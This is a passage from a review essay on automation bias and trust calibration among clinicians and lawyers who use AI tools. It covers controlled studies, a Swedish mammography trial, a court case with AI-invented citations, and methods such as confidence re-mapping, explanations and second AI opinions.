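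The physicians had less excuse in the second experiment. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the physicians did. The average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, yet the physicians still rated the drug at 47 for that group.

The AI probably caused only part of the error. In both experiments, the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have ignored the untreated patients, a mistake people can make with any treatment. The labels explain the gap of roughly 20 points between the two groups.

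The study also leaves unclear how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without attributing the classification to an AI, so people may defer to any official-looking classification. The researchers acknowledge that deferring could be reasonable for physicians who knew nothing about the disease or how the system had been tested. That defence weakens as the physicians see more patients. The researchers also warn that the task was much simpler than clinical work, and they relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors.

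After 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. These ratings did not predict how much of the drug they gave, so the physicians' stated trust in the AI revealed little about their reliance on it. The AI was useless throughout both experiments, and the researchers did not test whether physicians would have responded differently to an accurate system.

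### Wrong advice that professionals accepted

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

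*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who received error-free recommendations had the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed ones. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

No group worked without AI, so some of this drop may reflect the loss of good advice. The effect of the training is also unknown, because every participant had taken the course. Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial shows only that trained physicians still followed wrong advice.

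Radiologists should be better able to resist misplaced trust, since they can see the image the AI assessed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
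|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten right answers gave the radiologists a good reason to raise their trust. In the Beta-Binomial model, someone who expected 80% accuracy, and gave that expectation the weight of ten observed cases, should expect 90% after ten successes. It would then be reasonable for a radiologist who was less than 90% accurate alone to follow the AI, unless they had a particular reason to doubt its suggestion, such as having noticed something on the image that contradicted it. The figures don't show how often radiologists noticed such a contradiction.

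*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on 21 written cases, each with an AI recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and eleven were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then found out whether it was right and gained or lost ten points. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. Overall, they accepted about two-thirds of the recommendations, though fewer than half were right.

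Participants used some judgment in deciding which advice to accept. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, while rejecting every recommendation would have been right in 52%. They also trusted wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They seem to have had some sense of which advice was bad but often accepted it anyway. The averages don't prove that any individual did this, because the people who doubted a recommendation may not be the ones who accepted it.

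This was a small pilot study, and nobody independently checked the participants' credentials. A choice between accepting and rejecting advice is also simpler than clinical practice. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or waited. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that current evaluations often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

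Other research has found more resistance to bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians stayed as accurate as before when an AI gave them wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task.

Real consultations also provide some reassuring evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. However, the notes would also have differed little if the chatbot was accurate and the physicians reached the same conclusions, and the comparison does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

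### Right advice that professionals ignored

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment relied too little on an AI's advice. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it classified 19 of the 24 sets of images correctly. With its advice, the dermatologists were right 65% of the time. If they had always accepted the AI's classification, they would have been right about 79% of the time, making roughly 760 more correct judgements out of 5,350.

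The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat worse than they were. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong. So a dermatologist who had leaned towards "benign" and became unsure after seeing the AI's advice received no credit for the change. Even so, the dermatologists knew the system's overall accuracy and still relied on it much less than that accuracy warranted.

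An early trial with a chatbot had a similar result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, and the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so it was also well ahead of the physicians who could use it.

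That result no longer holds for every tool and way of working. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. It also describes recent work suggesting larger benefits when physicians receive training or the AI is part of a collaborative process.

Ignoring correct advice also does more harm as AI improves. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports that language models outperform physicians at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment. Many such comparisons use written cases, which favour the model because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. A physician who overrules an AI in a clinic may have information about the patient that the AI lacks.

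In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) avoided this problem by comparing two equally accurate sources. They surveyed 372 Danish family doctors from about a fifth of the country's primary care clinics. The doctors read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance that each had a urinary tract infection. They then saw a result from either a dipstick urine test or a hypothetical AI tool, and estimated the chance again.

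The doctors revised their estimates 41% less after the AI's result than after the dipstick's. About a third largely ignored the AI. These doctors worked in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing and clinical practice were similar to their colleagues'. Doctors were more likely to use the tool if they recognised that it used more data than they had, and less likely if they were sceptical of it or worried about its lack of transparency.

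The doctors also misinterpreted the AI's negative results. A dipstick test for infection detects 81% of infections but gives a correct negative result to only 58% of patients without one. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises it to 66% and a negative result lowers it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. The doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative.

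A doctor who moved their estimate 16 points in either direction would put the chance of infection after a negative result at 34% instead of 25%, and might prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic. The doctors did prescribe antibiotics more often after a negative result from the AI than after one from the dipstick. In this case, distrust of a new tool led to more treatment, even though such distrust can look like caution.

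When Huang and colleagues showed the doctors both results, the doctors also responded to the dipstick almost as much as if it were new evidence, even after learning that the AI had already taken it into account. Someone who counted a single positive dipstick twice would raise their estimate of the chance of infection from 50% to 66% and then to 79%. Two products that draw on the same test result could mislead a doctor in the same way.

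Experience seems to make professionals less likely to follow AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues, and the more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI even when it was right. Their scepticism is therefore useful when a system is poor, but it reduces the benefit they get from a good one.

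The dermatologists ignored most of the advice that correctly contradicted them, though it came from a system that was 79% accurate. The nurses and physicians accepted half the wrong advice from a system that was 48% accurate. The comparison is rough because the dermatologists were specialists who had already committed to an answer, but it shows that professionals do not automatically rely more on better systems.

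### A mammography trial with a fixed protocol

AI can improve results when a tested protocol determines how professionals use it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial that compared breast screening with and without AI support in about 106,000 women. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

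Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026. Most of the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% came from finding more cancers at screening. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate alone does not show how much the women benefited.

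This result is very different from that of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists who were also reading mammograms. The Swedish radiologists used a working product, while those in the experiment received simulated advice that was wrong in 30% of the later cases. The Swedish protocol also set in advance which mammograms needed a second reader, so the radiologists did not have to decide this based on their own trust in the AI.

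The trial measured the results of the whole screening process, not the radiologists' trust. The radiologists may still have accepted some incorrect AI output or rejected some that was correct. The trial also tested only one AI system, so another product would need its own evidence, even under the same protocol.

### Lawyers who did not check their sources

In law, the evidence is often easy to check, because a lawyer can look up a cited case. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a special master appointed by a US federal court to handle part of the dispute found that about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong. At least two of the cited cases did not exist. One lawyer had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to produce an outline, then sent it to colleagues at another firm, who did not know AI had helped write it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing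 the brief.

This is a clearer example of automation bias than accepting a diagnosis with an undetectable error, because a quick search would have exposed the invented cases. The special master wrote that he had found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, until he looked them up.

The lawyers had also combined the output of three products in one document, so their colleagues could not have judged each citation by the track record of the product that supplied it, even if they had known it. Court rulings can't show how often lawyers make this mistake, because courts rarely hear about the citations that lawyers check and correct.

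### How little is known about switching between products

The experiments with professionals varied many things, but none gave the same person two AI products of different reliability.

| Participants | How often the AI was wrong | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| 223 physicians, fictitious drug | Its labels were always meaningless | Whether the drug worked |
| 44 physicians, written cases | 3 of 6 cases, or none | Reliability, between groups |
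| 27 radiologists | None of the first 10, then 12 of 40 | Reliability, over time |
| 68 nurses and physicians | 11 of 21 cases | The cases and the time limit |
| 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 cases | Whether each piece of advice was right |
| 372 family doctors | As often as a dipstick | The source of the result |

The trial in Pakistan compared a reliable source of advice with an unreliable one, but each physician saw only one of them. The radiologists worked with what appeared to be a single system whose record got worse. Huang and colleagues came closest to comparing tools, since some of their doctors saw results from both an AI and a dipstick, but the dipstick was not an AI.

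These studies therefore can't show whether a doctor who moves from a good product to a poor one would notice the difference, or how quickly. They also can't show whether a bad experience with one diagnostic tool would lower the doctor's trust in another. The best evidence on those questions comes from the gauge experiments and the study of 13 fighter pilots described earlier, but their tasks were very different from diagnosis.

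An experiment could test whether doctors' trust is component-specific or system-wide by giving them two named tools for the same task, one right 95% of the time and the other 75%, and swapping the names for half the participants. If doctors checked the weaker tool more, that would indicate component-specific trust, while checking both equally would indicate system-wide trust.

### What high stakes change

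Mistakes matter more in high-stakes work, but several features of that work make it harder to learn how reliable a system is.

**Rare errors.** An AI system that is safe enough for high-stakes work should make few mistakes, so its users have few chances to learn from them. If two tools have error rates of 5% and 35%, a hospital needs to check about 25 cases with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, the hospital needs about 1,550 cases with each. One doctor might take years to verify that many, and the tools could change in the meantime.

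The experiments probably make learning look easier than it is, because their AI systems were wrong in 21% to 52% of the cases where advice could be simply right or wrong. But frequent errors may also make participants more suspicious than they would be of a product that almost always works, so over-reliance could be higher or lower in practice than in the experiments.

Doctors may find out late whether an AI's advice was right. A lab takes two to four days to confirm a urinary tract infection, but a doctor usually has to decide on treatment during the appointment. A cancer that screening misses may not be found for a year or more. The radiologist may never hear about the case, or may have forgotten by then what the AI recommended.

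Following an AI's advice can also remove the evidence that would expose its mistakes. A doctor who never orders further tests for patients whom an AI calls healthy will find few of its missed diagnoses. Similarly, the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments gave the drug to nearly every "high sensitivity" patient, so they rarely saw how such patients did without it. They saw every outcome immediately and still misjudged the drug, so fast feedback alone is not enough to prevent such errors. None of these experiments compared immediate with delayed feedback, so they can't show how much a delay adds to the problem.

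Time pressure makes checking an AI's output more of a burden. If an uncaught error is normally ten times as bad as the burden of a check, a busy shift that doubles that burden lowers the threshold for accepting output unchecked from a 90% chance that it is correct to 80%. A hurried doctor may therefore be right to check less, although this makes patients no safer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

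Choudhury and colleagues gave half their participants 45 seconds for each case and the other half unlimited time. The groups accepted 51% and 49% of the wrong recommendations, respectively, so people accept wrong advice even without a time limit. The physicians in Pakistan also had an average of more than twelve minutes for each case. Choudhury's two groups saw different cases, and the researchers did not design the study to compare them, so the similar rates do not show that time pressure is harmless.

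**Accountability.** Professionals usually answer for decisions they make with AI. According to Ashoo, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advises holding physicians accountable for any harm from the AI they use. This advice doesn't settle how courts assign liability. Skitka and colleagues found that accountability can make people more careful. In a simulated flight task, participants who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias.

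But knowing that an error would be serious does not necessarily help anyone find it. Ashoo describes a 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. No real patient was at risk, and actual danger might have more effect. But the lawyers in *Lacey* had a client and their own reputations to protect, and they still did not check.

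The two findings are compatible because being held accountable can make people look for errors they know how to find, but it can't give them knowledge they lack or reveal an error that leaves no trace. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, similarly warns in a brief against assuming that people will review AI output effectively and consistently. Higher stakes could also make doctors stick with a wrong diagnosis if they expect more blame for following a mistaken AI than for making the same mistake alone.

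## Ways to calibrate trust at the moment of decision

A doctor may know that an error would be serious without knowing which output contains one. Researchers have therefore tested giving users more information when they decide, changing who decides first, and changing which cases the AI handles. Some methods correct a user's general opinion of a product, such as the doctor's belief that tool B is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 65%. Others help the user tell a product's right answers from its wrong ones.

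### Five ways to present the same AI

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue that clinical AI products should show doctors how well the system did on similar past cases. They draw on an experiment with 272 American adults, reported in full in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Participants read a person's details, such as age, education and working hours, and predicted whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they were right.

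One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases:

- The first saw only the prediction.
- The second also learned at the start that the AI was 80% accurate.
- The third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction.
- The fourth saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people.

To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a simpler model to sort people into groups according to where the AI tended to be right or wrong. The display then showed the AI's success rate in that person's group.

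In four of the AI's eight errors, its confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which rightly warned participants that it might be wrong. In the other four, both figures were above 80%, which was misleading. The last three columns of the table are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the published regression results.

| What participants saw | Average score | Followed right advice | Followed confident errors | Followed doubtful errors |
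|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 96% | 94% | 50% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 48% |

Showing the confidence figure raised scores by 4.5 points compared with working alone, and showing the figure for similar people raised them by 3.5 points. These gains are about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, or between one and two more correct answers out of 40. Stating overall accuracy made no statistically significant difference.

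The group that saw only the AI's prediction is a fairer comparison, because Behzad and colleagues recruited the unaided group separately. Compared with the prediction-only group, the gain was 3.5 points from confidence and 2.5 points from similar cases. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gain from confidence was barely significant and the gain from similar cases was not significant.

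In the results published by Gurney and colleagues, showing either the AI's confidence or a figure for similar people made participants more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but confident. Compared with seeing only the prediction, the odds of following these errors were 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure and 1.9 times as high with the figure for similar people. Information about similar cases may have done less harm than confidence, but the difference was not significant. The results therefore do not support Gurney and colleagues' description of information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

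The design made this result likely, because the researchers chose only cases in which the two figures were on the same side of 80%. The experiment therefore couldn't test the situation in which a local track record should help most, which is when an AI is confident about a kind of case it usually gets wrong.

The gains also came mostly from accepting correct advice. According to the estimates in the table, participants followed 5.9 of the eight errors when they saw only the prediction and 5.8 when they also saw the AI's confidence. Seeing the confidence helped them reject errors when the AI's confidence was low but made them worse at rejecting errors when it was high, so the total barely changed. Where accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer, a higher average score may therefore bring little benefit.

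### Stating overall accuracy

An overall accuracy figure is meant to correct a user's mistaken general opinion of a product. It takes a few seconds to read and can help the user decide whether to check the product's output at all, but it can't show which answers are wrong. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, showing the figure raised the odds of following both right and wrong advice by about a third, although only the increase for right advice was statistically significant.

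The lack of improvement is weak evidence against stating accuracy, because participants had little to gain from the figure. They were right 78% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time, so even copying every prediction would have gained them only two percentage points. The figure would help the doctor with tools A and B much more. Knowing that A was right 95% of the time and B 65%, the doctor could accept A's output and check B's, at least when errors do little enough harm for A to meet the threshold.

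However, users may not act on the figure. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment knew that their AI was about 80% accurate and still ignored most of its useful corrections. In one of the gauge experiments, an unreliable aid lowered trust in neighbouring aids even when participants had accurate information about each one. An overall figure can also mislead when a product's accuracy varies between tasks, as with the model that handled most documents well but failed at reconciling accounts.

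### Showing confidence for each case

A confidence figure can direct a user's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, but only if the system is more confident when it is right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when this is true and when it is not. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

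The AI was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence matched its correctness, meaning it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and on the other five its confidence was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when confidence matched correctness and by only 2 points when it didn't.

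Fregosi and colleagues report the harm as odds, which convert to the percentages below.

| Situation | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first, AI wrong: user ends up wrong | 32% | 12% |
| User wrong at first, AI right: user stays wrong | 35% | 86% |

When the AI expressed low confidence, participants were less likely to be misled by wrong advice but also less likely to benefit from right advice. Participants who started with a wrong answer still had a wrong answer 86% of the time after the AI gave right advice with low confidence. A product that hedges everything could therefore do as much harm as one that always sounds certain, by causing under-reliance.

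The experiment probably exaggerates the difference that better confidence figures would make in practice, because the figures in real products are seldom so clearly right or wrong. The matched and mismatched cases also used different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles. Participants were members of the public, and a specialist with strong opinions about a case might pay less attention to the label.

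Fregosi and colleagues also describe earlier work in which making an AI seem more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight. But exaggerating confidence would be risky for someone who uses several products, because the same exaggeration that corrects undue doubt about a good product would make them rely too much on a poor one.

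### When 90% confident means different things

Confidence figures from different products are not comparable unless someone checks them against outcomes. When two products each report 90% confidence, one may be right 90% of the time and the other 70%. A hospital can correct for this through re-mapping, which means recording each product's stated confidence, checking which answers were right, and replacing the stated figure with the observed success rate.

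In the invented log below, each of three products gave 200 answers at each confidence level. The percentages in brackets are what users would see after re-mapping.

| Product's stated confidence | Product X: right answers | Product Y: right answers | Product Z: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 130 (65%) |
| 70% | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) | 130 (65%) |
| 50% | 100 (50%) | 110 (55%) | 130 (65%) |
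| Discrimination score | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Suppose missing an error is four times as bad as having to check an answer. Accepting an answer unchecked is then worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. A user who took the original figures at face value would accept every answer marked 90%, letting through 20 errors from X, 60 from Y and 70 from Z. After re-mapping, the user would accept only X's most confident answers and check everything else.

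Re-mapping fixes confidence calibration but does not improve discrimination here. Product Z's figures become perfectly calibrated, but every answer has the same 65% confidence, so the user still can't tell which ones to check. Y's figures are a little more useful, but its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones only slightly more often than chance. Re-mapping leaves Y's discrimination score at 0.57 because it changes the numbers without changing their order. To improve the score, the product would need a better signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

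The log needs to be large. With 140 right answers out of 200, the true success rate is probably between 63% and 76%, but with 14 out of 20 it could be from 48% to 85%, too wide a range to help much. The log also needs to include a fair sample of the answers that users accepted. If staff record outcomes only when they suspect a mistake, the log will make the product look worse than it is. Each product needs its own log, and a major update or a new kind of task may require another.

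Re-mapping should remove one source of confusion, since the same number would mean the same chance of being right in every product. But the case for it rests on arithmetic, and experiments have not yet shown whether people who work with several products make better decisions with re-mapped figures.

### Showing performance on similar past cases

Information about similar past cases has the same advantage for people who use several products. A success rate is the share of answers that were right, so it means the same thing whatever confidence scale a product uses. It can also reveal where a product is overconfident. For example, a fracture tool might report 95% confidence on children's X-rays but have been right on only 70% of them.

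Deciding which cases count as similar is difficult. A broad group, such as all X-rays, includes many cases that have little bearing on the current patient. A narrow one, such as wrist X-rays of children under five, may contain too few cases to give a reliable success rate. If a success rate of 82.5% came from 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 91%. Doctors should therefore see the number of cases as well as the percentage.

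The grouping can also miss what made past cases difficult. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, the model that sorted people into groups was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI would be right. A case involving a new scanner, a rare disease or an unusual patient might resemble past cases in the records but differ in a way that makes the AI less reliable. The method then gives the user a reassuring figure that doesn't reflect the higher risk of error.

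### Explaining the AI's answer

Explanations are supposed to help users recognise wrong advice by showing its basis. They can work if users can check that basis, but a plausible explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI classified ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

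| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. Explanations seem to have made participants rely on the AI more without making them better at judging it. If these effects held for other systems, written explanations would raise users' average accuracy above that of the plain answer when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, and lower it otherwise. For someone who uses several products, equally fluent explanations would therefore help when they came from a reliable product and hurt when they came from an unreliable one.

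Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice had little effect on the doctors' accuracy, which the researchers interpret as resilience. But without AI the doctors named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few right answers for wrong advice to change. Medical students did the same task, and a larger share of them than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right. This comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that expertise offers some protection.

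The format of an explanation matters for specialists too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others each saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

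When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues followed it 63–80% of the time if it came in a list, about 30% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25–31% of the time if it came with almost no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list, not with the nearly unexplained diagnosis.

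The accuracy of the advice also differed between groups. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences. It disappeared when they included only cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, though that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

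The step-by-step diagnoses also take longer to read. They averaged 189 words and the plain ones 63, a difference of about half a minute per case. For a radiologist with 100 cases a day, that would add 50 minutes of reading.

Other research is just as mixed. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation, and explanations in words led to over-reliance. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explaining an AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions. But *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that when an algorithm chose which pieces of AI-written analysis to show people, they made more accurate predictions and, in an income task, relied less on wrong predictions.

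*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, 53 of them on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those, 38 reported benefits and 22 found problems such as extra mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven found both. An explanation is most likely to help when checking it is easier than redoing the task. A reference to a page in the patient's notes is easy to check, but a confident description of an "irregular border" may not help someone who can't recognise one.

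### Asking for the user's judgement first

A user who sees the AI's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. Some systems therefore hide the answer until the user has recorded their own. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not always improve the final decision. Xu and colleagues had some participants answer before seeing the advice and others answer with the advice in view, then reconsider without it. Final accuracy was about the same for both groups, among doctors as well as the public. But seeing the advice first increased the share of participants who were never right when the AI was wrong. The increase averaged 8 percentage points among the public, which was not statistically significant, and reached 19 points among doctors who saw written explanations.

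That measure is rough because members of the public each saw only two images that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed between melanoma and mole would get both wrong a quarter of the time, and would then look like someone who had deferred to it.

The main danger of answering first is that people become attached to their answers. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. Keeping a confident answer is sensible if confident people are usually right. The dermatologists described earlier also answered first, and they accepted only a tenth of the corrections that would have helped them.

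Showing advice only when people ask for it has a similar problem. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Those who asked for the AI's advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than those who saw it automatically. Participants who didn't ask did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Neither on-demand advice nor other ways of delaying it significantly improved overall performance.

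Answering first also takes away much of the time AI would save, since the user has to do the whole task. It makes most sense when the user is good at the task and an overlooked error would have serious consequences. A beginner who is usually wrong benefits less from it.

### Systems that abstain or hand over cases

An AI system can also decline to answer when it is uncertain, or pass the case to a person, so the user doesn't have to interpret a confidence figure. Medical Economics (2026) reports that MIT researchers have developed a framework for medical AI that shows when the system lacks confidence and prompts the doctor to gather more information.

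A study of professional radiologists gives a reason to divide cases in this way. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which makes agreement between the two seem more reassuring than it is. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, giving each case either to a person or to the AI is usually better than having a person decide with the AI's help.

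Handing over cases works only if the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For products X and Y in the table above, an error again counts as much as four checks. Checking all 600 answers from either product takes 600 checks. If the hospital accepts X's 200 most confident answers and has a doctor check the other 400, it misses 20 errors, which count as 80 checks, so the total is 480. With Y, the same rule misses 60 errors and the total is 640, which is worse than checking everything.

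The method can't catch confident errors, and it may make them harder to notice if users assume that the system abstains from every doubtful case. The cases it hands over are also likely to be difficult for people, so a doctor's average accuracy, for example, is a poor guide to the doctor's accuracy on those cases.

The best evidence from real patients is the Swedish mammography trial described in the previous section, in which screening with AI found more cancers with less reading work. The AI's risk score determined only how many radiologists read each image, so the trial supports using AI to direct human attention but does not show that AI can safely handle the easy cases alone.

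### Practice with feedback

Practice lets users see a product succeed and fail before they depend on it. It can correct a mistaken general opinion and may teach users which kinds of cases the product handles badly. Gurney and colleagues suggest that calibration develops more through exposure to a system than through explanation, because participants in the 272-person experiment made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI. But every group in that experiment had the same amount of practice and feedback, so the results can't show what either contributed.

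As earlier sections described, Biswas and colleagues' participants and the physicians who treated an invented disease all saw the result of every case but learned too little from it.

A short practice session may also contain too few errors. If a product is wrong 2% of the time, a user who practises on ten cases has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions before the AI began to fail had this experience. A trainer can add known errors to the practice cases, but users may then conclude that the product fails more often than it does. The trainer should state the true error rate and use the added errors to show users what the product's mistakes look like.

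Practice takes time once for each product, with a refresher after a major update. That may be worthwhile for a tool a doctor uses every day but excessive for one they open twice a year.

### A second AI opinion

Comparing the answers of two AIs can reveal possible errors, even if neither AI's confidence scores are useful. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The comparison exposes fewer errors the more often both AIs make the same mistakes.

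Suppose two AIs are each wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and a doctor checks only the cases where they disagree. Suppose also that a check always finds the right answer, and that each check counts as a loss of 1 and each uncaught error as a loss of 10.

| Correlation between errors | Cases to check | First AI's errors caught | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 28 |
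| 0.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 of 10 | 6.4 | 71.2 |

Checking all 100 cases would cost 100, so the second AI is useful in both rows, at least if it costs nothing to run. But when the two AIs' errors are correlated, the second misses most of the first's mistakes. If an error cost 100, the second row's total would rise to about 647, so the doctor should check every case.

The method fails when users treat agreement as proof. Users may also feel pressure to conform when several AIs agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines this concern through experiments in which panels of different sizes gave advice on predictions about income, reoffending and dating. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists using just one AI tended to treat related evidence as independent, which would be an even greater problem with two. A hospital could reduce the risk by showing the second AI's answer only when it disagrees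 with the first, so that agreement does not reassure users too much.

### Feeling calibrated and making better decisions

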